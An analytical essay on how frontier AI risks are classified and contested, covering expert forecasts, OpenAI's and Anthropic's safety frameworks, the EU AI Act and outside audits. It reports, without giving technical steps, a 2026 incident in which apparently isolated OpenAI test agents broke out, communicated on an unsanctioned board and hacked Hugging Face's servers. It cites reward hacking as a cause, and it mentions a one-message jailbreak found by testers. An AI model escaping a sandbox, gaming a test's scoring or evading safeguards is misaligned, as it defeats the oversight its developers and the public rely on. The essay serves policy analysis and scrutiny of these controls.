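The Forecasting Research Institute ran a stronger test of the same idea, published in 2024. In this "adversarial collaboration", 22 people who disagreed about AI spent weeks examining one another's arguments and looking for the questions that divided them. The concerned group, all specialists, ended with a median estimate of 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with excellent records on other questions, ended at 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other, so unfamiliarity can't explain the gap, at least among these 22 people.

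The two groups also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. They expected one of the most informative to close only about 5% of the gap between their forecasts, or 1 of 20 percentage points. They agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction or other severe harm to humanity within the next thousand years.

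The Institute's 2026 panel suggests that the arrival date of advanced AI isn't the main point of disagreement either. In a survey that April and May, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, both assuming it arrives before 2100. The Institute used a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must be better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If superforecasters in general are as sceptical of catastrophe as those in the 2024 study, their scepticism doesn't come from expecting slower AI development than the experts expect.

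### Facts, evidence and values

The dispute over whether people could switch off a misbehaving system is about facts. In principle, someone could settle it by trying, although the answer for today's models may not hold for later ones.

That doubt leads to the dispute over the quality of the evidence. Field cites the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an "engineering" approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, and a "philosophy" approach, which uses thought experiments about very advanced ones. People who take the engineering approach find hardly any evidence in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. One of Field's respondents complained that a passage offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". For people who take the philosophy approach, a good record with current models is weak evidence about a superintelligence, which could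 be far more dangerous.

Optimists and pessimists would also disagree about whether more research will help. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a question that research might resolve, but they also say that evidence is unlikely to settle the differences between the camps. Both statements could be true, because a study might persuade a newcomer with no settled view without changing Yudkowsky's or LeCun's mind. A screening board would then have to decide whether an uncertainty counts as reducible if the research convinces only some of the experts.

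Two people with the same p(doom) could still disagree about policy because their values differ. If both put it at 1%, one might think that losing all future generations outweighs everything else, while the other might refuse to restrict people's freedom for an unproven danger. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) accepts that advanced AI could pose extreme risks but argues that researchers with limited resources should tackle more urgent harms first. That ranking rests partly on a forecast and partly on a judgement about how much present victims count compared with possible future ones.

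These disagreements over values would support the label "ambiguous" and a wide public discussion. None of the positions in the first table implies that label, because the people who hold them mostly argue about what AI will do. Narayanan and Kapoor come closest when they ask for policies that people with very different values could accept.

### Three hazards, three classes

"Frontier AI" covers several hazards, and a person may know a lot about one and very little about another.

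The evidence is best for cyber misuse, in which criminals or governments use AI to attack computers. Such attacks are common and leave records, so experts can soon find out whether their predictions were right. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought automated tools for finding software flaws tended to favour defenders, who can search their own systems first. In May 2026 they warned that AI might upset this balance for a time. That September, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, they called cyberattacks an urgent risk and said they had underestimated how quickly AI's cyber abilities could improve. Their position on cyber misuse has moved from roughly the complex class towards the uncertain one, though they still call their general view of AI "normal".

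For biological misuse, in which someone uses AI to help make a biological weapon, there are very few past attacks to learn from. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the danger is real but don't regard it as specific to AI. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can make each of these harder to acquire. This suggests a complex risk with a known chain of causes.

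AI can still make an attack much more likely to succeed if it helps with only some of the steps. Suppose an attack needs four steps, and an amateur has a 10% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all four is 1 in 10,000. If AI raises the chance to 50% on two of the steps, the overall chance becomes 1 in 400, which is 25 times as high. An expert who had good figures for each step could call the risk complex, but one who didn't know how far AI can replace practical skill would have to call it uncertain.

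Loss of control means an AI system acts outside its developers' or users' control. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a catastrophe from which nobody could recover. *Engineering a Safer World* describes loss of control as an unfolding process in which weaknesses in organisations and monitoring may reinforce one another. That would suit the complex class, because safety engineers already study such processes in other industries. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic loss of control speculative, which suits the uncertain class.

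According to Narayanan and Kapoor's May 2026 essay, the journalist Derek Thompson agrees with them that AI's effects on jobs have so far looked like those of a normal technology, since unemployment was below 5% and economic growth was about average. But he considers AI abnormal in its cyber and biological risks, and thinks these could justify restrictions on what companies may release. The two views are compatible because a company has to reorganise before AI can replace many of its workers, while an attacker can cause harm without any such reorganisation, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge.

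A single label for frontier AI would hide these differences. A board that considered each hazard separately could screen DNA orders without deciding whether a superintelligence would want to survive.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. Five days later OpenAI said the system was its own. OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet.

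In August METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR's investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored. Olson (2026) writes in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* that OpenAI's own report pointed to "reward hacking" (getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend), extreme persistence and unauthorised communication.

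Few people disputed that the break-in had happened, but they disagreed about what kind of problem it was. Narayanan and Kapoor's September essay describes two main reactions. Many AI safety researchers saw a crisis of alignment that will get worse as agents learn to hide their reasoning, which the IRGC would class as an uncertain risk. Many cybersecurity practitioners saw a company that had neglected basic precautions, which would make the risk a simple one with well-known remedies. Narayanan and Kapoor look for a middle ground. They agree with the practitioners that OpenAI's protections were inadequate, and they think existing methods would have prevented this incident. They also agree with the safety researchers that new technical and policy measures are urgent, because controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem. Their position seems to imply something closer to a complex risk.

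Others interpreted the incident according to their existing beliefs. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* quotes Soares calling the incident "GPT's first felony", but compares it with the Morris worm, a graduate student's experiment that disabled about 10% of the internet in 1988 and led to better defences. Olson blames inadequate safeguards and says OpenAI had failed to act on warning signs months earlier. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, attacks a podcaster's story of secret AI "civilizations" and quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who accepts that the agents did unexpectedly bad things but considers such language misleading.

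In late October, Higgins (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that OpenAI hadn't properly restricted the agents and that panicked reactions had already done damage. A month later, Leahy discussed the incident on the Future of Life Institute podcast *What the Hugging Face Incident Reveals About AI Agent Swarms*.

It would be unfair to call all of this stubbornness. An event should change people's minds only if one side's theory made it much more likely than the other's did. Suppose that an agent in a badly secured test has a 90% chance of breaking out if advanced AI is catastrophically dangerous, and an 80% chance if it isn't. Someone who started with a p(doom) of 1% should then move to about 1.1%, and someone who started at 95% should move to about 95.5%. Both would be reasoning correctly, and the gap between them would hardly change. (Somebody who really started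 at 0% could never move at all. Field cites a 2023 post in which LeCun put the figure below 1%, which at least leaves room for evidence.)

The incident was more informative about narrower questions. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that a dangerous system would fail its tests before anyone gave it power over important matters, but here the harm happened during a test. They now say they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also think the incident supports their view that trouble will appear gradually, since the agents were bad at hiding their traces and came to public attention while still far from causing serious harm. A pessimist could object that an agent that hid its traces well wouldn't have been noticed.

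The quality of OpenAI's test environment limits what anyone can learn about agents under better control. OpenAI was using a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym, according to a ZDNET article reposted by SoylentNews. Dawn Song, one of its developers, said that they had designed it to run in isolation with tightly restricted network access, but that companies could substitute their own arrangements. An escape would be much harder to blame on carelessness if security experts had inspected the environment beforehand and judged it sound. If agents repeatedly failed to escape from such an environment, pessimists would have to account for that, though Yudkowsky and Soares could still reply that a superintelligence would do better.

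## Who classifies frontier AI now, and who can contest the result?

Developers rank frontier AI models by the damage they could do, and the European Union puts AI products into legal tiers. No rules that companies or governments now apply to frontier AI use the IRGC's governance classes, which sort risks into simple, complex, uncertain and ambiguous. The current labels are closer to the zones of the IRGC's traffic light, because they describe how much harm is possible rather than how well anyone understands it. The people who assign these labels must still decide whether a model has reached a given level, often before experts agree on what the tests prove.

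### The company as its own screening board

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. For each ability, a model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger and "Critical" if it creates a kind of danger with no ready precedent. OpenAI has promised not to deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model is Critical, the company must also halt development until it has specified suitable controls.

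OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends a label. The chief executive or a delegate appoints the group and makes the final decision, and can reject the group's advice or decide without it. A board committee can review the decision, and the board may reverse it. Employees can raise concerns, but the framework describes no appeal for outsiders. Independent experts may test a model or give an opinion if OpenAI thinks the case warrants it.

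OpenAI's framework conflicts with Renn's scheme in how it handles poor knowledge. OpenAI fully tracks a danger only if it can measure the ability behind it. Abilities it can't yet measure well, such as working for long periods without human direction, go on a separate research list with fewer fixed duties. Poor knowledge can therefore put a hazard in the less demanding group, whereas Renn treats it as a reason for precaution.

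### A label without proof

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, and treated it as High for biology. OpenAI defines High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document for the release, the company acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this.

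The outside evidence was mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the agent ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four, while an earlier model, o3, had averaged 1.5. On hard virology questions, the agent did no better than o3. Seven other experts thought the agent could greatly help people with laboratory experience, but they found errors that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

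OpenAI's main argument was that its earlier models had already been close to High, and several small improvements could push a model past that threshold even if none of them looked important. If each release is 5% more capable than the last, capability doubles in about fifteen releases, but a tester who compares each release only with the one before never sees a large jump. OpenAI later gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same precautionary label. *Risky Business*, a Nuclear Threat Initiative analysis, recommended the approach to other developers.

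OpenAI first applied the High label for hacking in February 2026, to the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering useful flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It used one test for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI considers passing them necessary but not sufficient for High, partly because its practice networks lack the defences of a well-protected target. It still treated the model as High because it could not "rule out" that the model had reached that level.

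The difference between neighbouring labels can be small. OpenAI had rated the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High, saying it lacked the necessary consistency. On the consistency test, the old model scored 87% and the new one 90%. The test had 34 challenges with three attempts at each, so the gap was about three attempts out of 102. OpenAI also considered other evidence, so these three attempts may not have decided the classification, but luck could have decided it under a rule based on this test alone.

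Public statements can also easily omit the doubt. Fortune (2026) reported that on the day of the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. Someone who read only his post would think OpenAI had established that the model had the ability.

### What "cannot rule out" changes

Suppose 20 of 100 models have a dangerous ability. All 20 trigger a company's warning tests, and so do 20 of the 80 harmless models. Only 8 of the dangerous models do something that proves the ability beyond dispute.

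| The company applies the label when | Models labelled | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has shown the ability | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| Nobody can rule the ability out | 40 | 0 | 20 |

The second rule catches 12 more dangerous models than the first, but it also restricts 20 more harmless ones. It is the better rule if missing a dangerous model does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as restricting a harmless one. People can accept the same test results and still disagree about the rule because they weigh these two errors differently.

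The second rule has an advantage in a second-order dispute because an optimist and a pessimist can agree that it applies without agreeing on what a model can actually do. Both can see that the model passed three tests, much as experts A, B and C could agree that a new process had no operating records.

Taken literally, though, the "cannot rule out" rule would cover every model. OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out, so a low score can't rule out High capability. In practice, OpenAI lets its advisers conclude that a model scoring below the test thresholds isn't High. "Cannot rule out" therefore means roughly that the model reached the thresholds on tests chosen as warning signs, and whoever chooses those tests decides how much doubt is enough to classify a model as High.

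The framework doesn't oblige OpenAI to use this standard either. It calls for a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so the company could require stronger proof for its next model without breaking its own rules.

### The other half of the Codex decision

OpenAI was less cautious in deciding whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. Its framework prescribes them when the company uses a High cyber model widely in-house. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need them because it lacked "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out long tasks without human direction.

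Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking commitments that a California law, SB 53, made binding in January 2026. OpenAI denied this and called the framework's wording ambiguous. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

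Each side can cite part of the framework. It describes hacking ability as a threat to OpenAI's own controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, but the adjoining list of required safeguards does not include that condition.

The burden of proof matters more than the wording. OpenAI assumed the model had the hacking ability because it couldn't rule that out, but assumed the model lacked autonomy because the model "did not demonstrate" any. Yet OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for autonomy and relied on rough substitutes. If it had applied the first standard to both abilities, it would probably have needed the extra safeguards. It also acknowledged that its internal monitoring, which checked activity after the fact, would not have been adequate for that purpose.

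SB 53 gives outsiders some leverage, because violations can bring penalties of millions of dollars. But the law requires developers to follow a safety framework they write themselves and to describe their compliance honestly. A judge could rule that OpenAI had misread its framework without deciding whether "High" was the right label. A company that fears such a case could also write a weaker framework. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

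### Anthropic's margin

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy assigns AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are sets of protections. ASL-2 covers opportunistic attempts to steal a model, while ASL-3 is meant to also stop sophisticated attackers who don't work for a government. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the policy required the higher level if a model had reached a danger threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below one. This rule is precautionary because the developer has to establish that a model is safe enough for the lower level.

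Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 without having determined whether the model needed them. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had begun preparing before it had a model that required the protections because it expected later models to come closer to the threshold. Preparing early was sensible, since a company that starts building safeguards only after a worrying test result has a strong reason to dismiss that result.

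Anthropic called its decision to treat a model as if it had reached ASL-3 "precautionary and provisional". A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* wondered how such a model differs from one that has actually reached ASL-3. Users won't notice any difference, but the distinction matters if better tests give reassuring results, because a company that had only failed to rule out a danger can relax its protections without admitting a mistake. In either case, Anthropic decides whether the new tests are good enough.

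Developers can also change what a label leads to, and both Anthropic and OpenAI make it depend partly on competitors. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and, according to Semafor, dropped its promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, saying it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's framework has a narrower exception. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, as long as it announces the change, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and remains more protective than the other developer.

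### How Astra became Critical

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, outsiders contested one of the company's labels. Several critics argued in Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (2026) that the models involved had reached the Critical level for hacking. A model meets OpenAI's definition of that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

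Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the definition covered the break-in, but noted that the flaws might not have been severe enough. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed the Critical label. The company didn't answer Nolan's questions about this and promised a technical report instead.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in, as High. It gave no label for the other, unreleased model. The main news was about Astra, a third model that had played no part in the break-in. After several days of internal tests and expert advice, OpenAI had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra.

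OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring all of the model's activity as an agent, and said it would have government agencies and selected safety groups test the model. This was less than a complete halt. The framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate controls, and OpenAI judges whether they are adequate. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, also gives the preliminary evidence about Astra as a reason to strengthen safeguards throughout training.

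By 1 September, OpenAI had better evidence. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model got a perfect score on a public test of hacking skill, but OpenAI distrusted the result because Astra might have seen the answers during training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in a browser component. While taking it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system. The label had previously rested on doubt, but OpenAI now said that Astra met the Critical threshold.

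A sceptic could argue that one browser and one operating system aren't "many" critical systems. OpenAI may have unpublished evidence that answers this objection, or it may think Astra meets the second part of the definition. No outside body had to approve OpenAI's interpretation of the definition.

OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing the model's Critical label. In the same announcement, it declared the safeguards sufficient for release. The company had chosen both the label and the safeguards, and had judged whether the safeguards worked.

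### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act takes some of these decisions away from developers. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, describes its four tiers for AI systems, which depend mainly on how people use them: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and classifies the most capable as posing "systemic risk". The procedure has five steps:

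1. Under Article 51, a model belongs in this category if its abilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do if the developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it.
2. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition, or of learning that it will.
3. Article 52 allows the developer to argue that its model is an exception because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the label stays.
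4. The Commission can also designate a model below the limit, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Article 90 requires the panel to give reasons for an alert.
5. Six months after a designation, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new, objective and detailed reasons. If the Commission keeps the label, the developer must wait another six months to ask again.

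Ten thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second will reach the limit in about 29 days. LeCun and Yudkowsky could agree on that count even though they disagree about the risk. A developer can't avoid the label with LeCun's general argument that language models won't reach human-level intelligence, because it has to show why its own model is an exception. In effect, lawmakers have decided against the confident optimists in advance. A labelled model isn't banned, but its developer must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attack.

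The amount of computation used in training is only a proxy for danger, and better methods may produce a dangerous model with fewer operations. The fourth step covers this possibility, but it returns the Commission to the original difficulty of judging what a model can do while experts disagree.

Only the developer has the right to ask for reassessment. A campaigner who thinks the Commission has overlooked a dangerous model can write to the scientific panel but can't demand a decision. A small company that builds its product on a labelled model can complain that the developer has broken the Act, but it can't ask the Commission to remove the label. The developer can also go to court, where judges would probably look mainly for manifest errors, as they did when Pfizer sued over its antibiotic.

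### Exempting oneself

The Act gives providers more freedom in the high-risk tier, which includes AI for hiring, education and law enforcement. Under Article 6, a provider may exempt a product in these areas from the tier if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Software that puts job applications into a standard format might qualify, but software that ranks the applicants would not. The provider must document its reasons, and the authorities can review them and overrule the provider.

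Nobody has to approve the exemption before the product goes on sale, so officials may not discover an unjustified one until a rejected applicant complains. According to The National Law Review, amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026 postpone the duties for this tier to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Providers will gain little from an exemption until those duties apply.

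In effect, a developer must justify a lower label for a very powerful model, whereas the authorities must find fault with an ordinary product's exemption. This is reasonable if mistakes about powerful models do more damage. Fry objects to risk tiers more fundamentally, arguing that some AI technologies present uncertainties nobody can calculate and that choosing the categories means deciding whose interests matter most. Counting operations avoids the calculation, but somebody still had to decide which harms deserved a category.

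### Outside checks

Most other outsiders can comment on a developer's label but can't change it.

| Who checks | What they can do | Can they change the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing institutes | Test a model before release, by agreement with the developer | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Watch the developer's work from inside | Only if the developer gives them that power |
| Auditors | Compare the developer's conduct with its promises | No, but they can report a breach |
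| California's attorney general | Seek penalties when a developer breaks its own framework | Not directly |
| European Commission | Designate general-purpose models and reject rebuttals | Yes, for the EU's category |

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute both tested GPT-5.3-Codex before its release. In about ten hours, the British testers found a way around its safeguards that worked with a single message. Given up to 200 tries, this method got forbidden answers to about 78% of a set of test requests. The American testers used the model to find new flaws in real software. OpenAI published both results but doesn't describe any power for either body to stop the release or change the label. Their findings still help outsiders, because a developer that ignored a worrying result would later have to explain why.

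Embedded evaluators would be harder to surprise because they could see evidence before the developer decided what to publish. Anthropic committed to admitting them in September 2026, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. But a developer could still keep an unwelcome opinion private unless the evaluators can publish without its permission.

That month six technology companies also signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that rejects its auditor's view of a label breaks no law. Auditors have a stronger position in Illinois, which has an audit law, but an audit can find that a developer fully complied with a rule even when the rule is bad.

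*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that regulators decide, through a democratic process, how much risk society will accept. Its model is American aviation, where the regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The paper argues that AI developers currently set the acceptable risk implicitly when they choose their safeguards, and that few outsiders can tell what it is.

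A public limit would stop developers from changing the threshold to suit a product. But somebody would still have to work out which test score corresponds to, say, a 10% yearly chance that someone uses a model to damage critical infrastructure. Campos and colleagues would base such estimates on experts' judgements and measurements. If the experts disagreed as widely as A and B do, the regulator would have no agreed way to tell whether a model had exceeded the limit.

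### Better information, mixed motives

Developers have an advantage in classifying their own models because they see the evidence first. Outsiders could not have identified the danger from Astra in early August 2026, because they hadn't tested it. As with any producer, a developer's admissions of danger are more credible than its reassurances.

However, a frightening label can also be good publicity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduces Astra as the company's most capable widely available model and, in the next sentence, as its first to reach Critical. Suppose a developer announces a danger for 80% of its dangerous models and 5% of its harmless ones. Someone who initially thought a model was 50% likely to be dangerous should be 94% confident after the announcement. If the developer likes the attention and announces a danger for 40% of its harmless models instead of 5%, the figure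 falls to 67%.

### Objecting to too much caution

An unnecessary label often burdens users. A hospital engineer checking her own network for weaknesses could easily lose a day's work if a safeguard interrupted her. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. Earlier, on a deliberately difficult set of examples, only 24% of the answers flagged by a monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex belonged to the categories it was meant to detect.

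OpenAI lets such users verify their identity to keep access to more hacking functions. This may solve the engineer's problem, but she has no way to argue that the model should never have been given the label.

Too much caution is also harder to detect than too little, because when no harm occurs, the developer can credit its safeguards. Classifying Astra as Critical limits the evidence that anyone could use to contest the classification. To show that Astra falls short of Critical, independent testers would need the version with its full hacking ability, which OpenAI initially gives to only a small group because of the classification.

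A fair procedure would let people challenge a label as either too high or too low. Any qualified outsider could submit evidence, the developer would have to answer in writing by a fixed date, and someone the developer did not appoint would rule on the dispute. Sceptics would also need supervised access to the full model, since otherwise only the developer and its chosen testers could produce the evidence.
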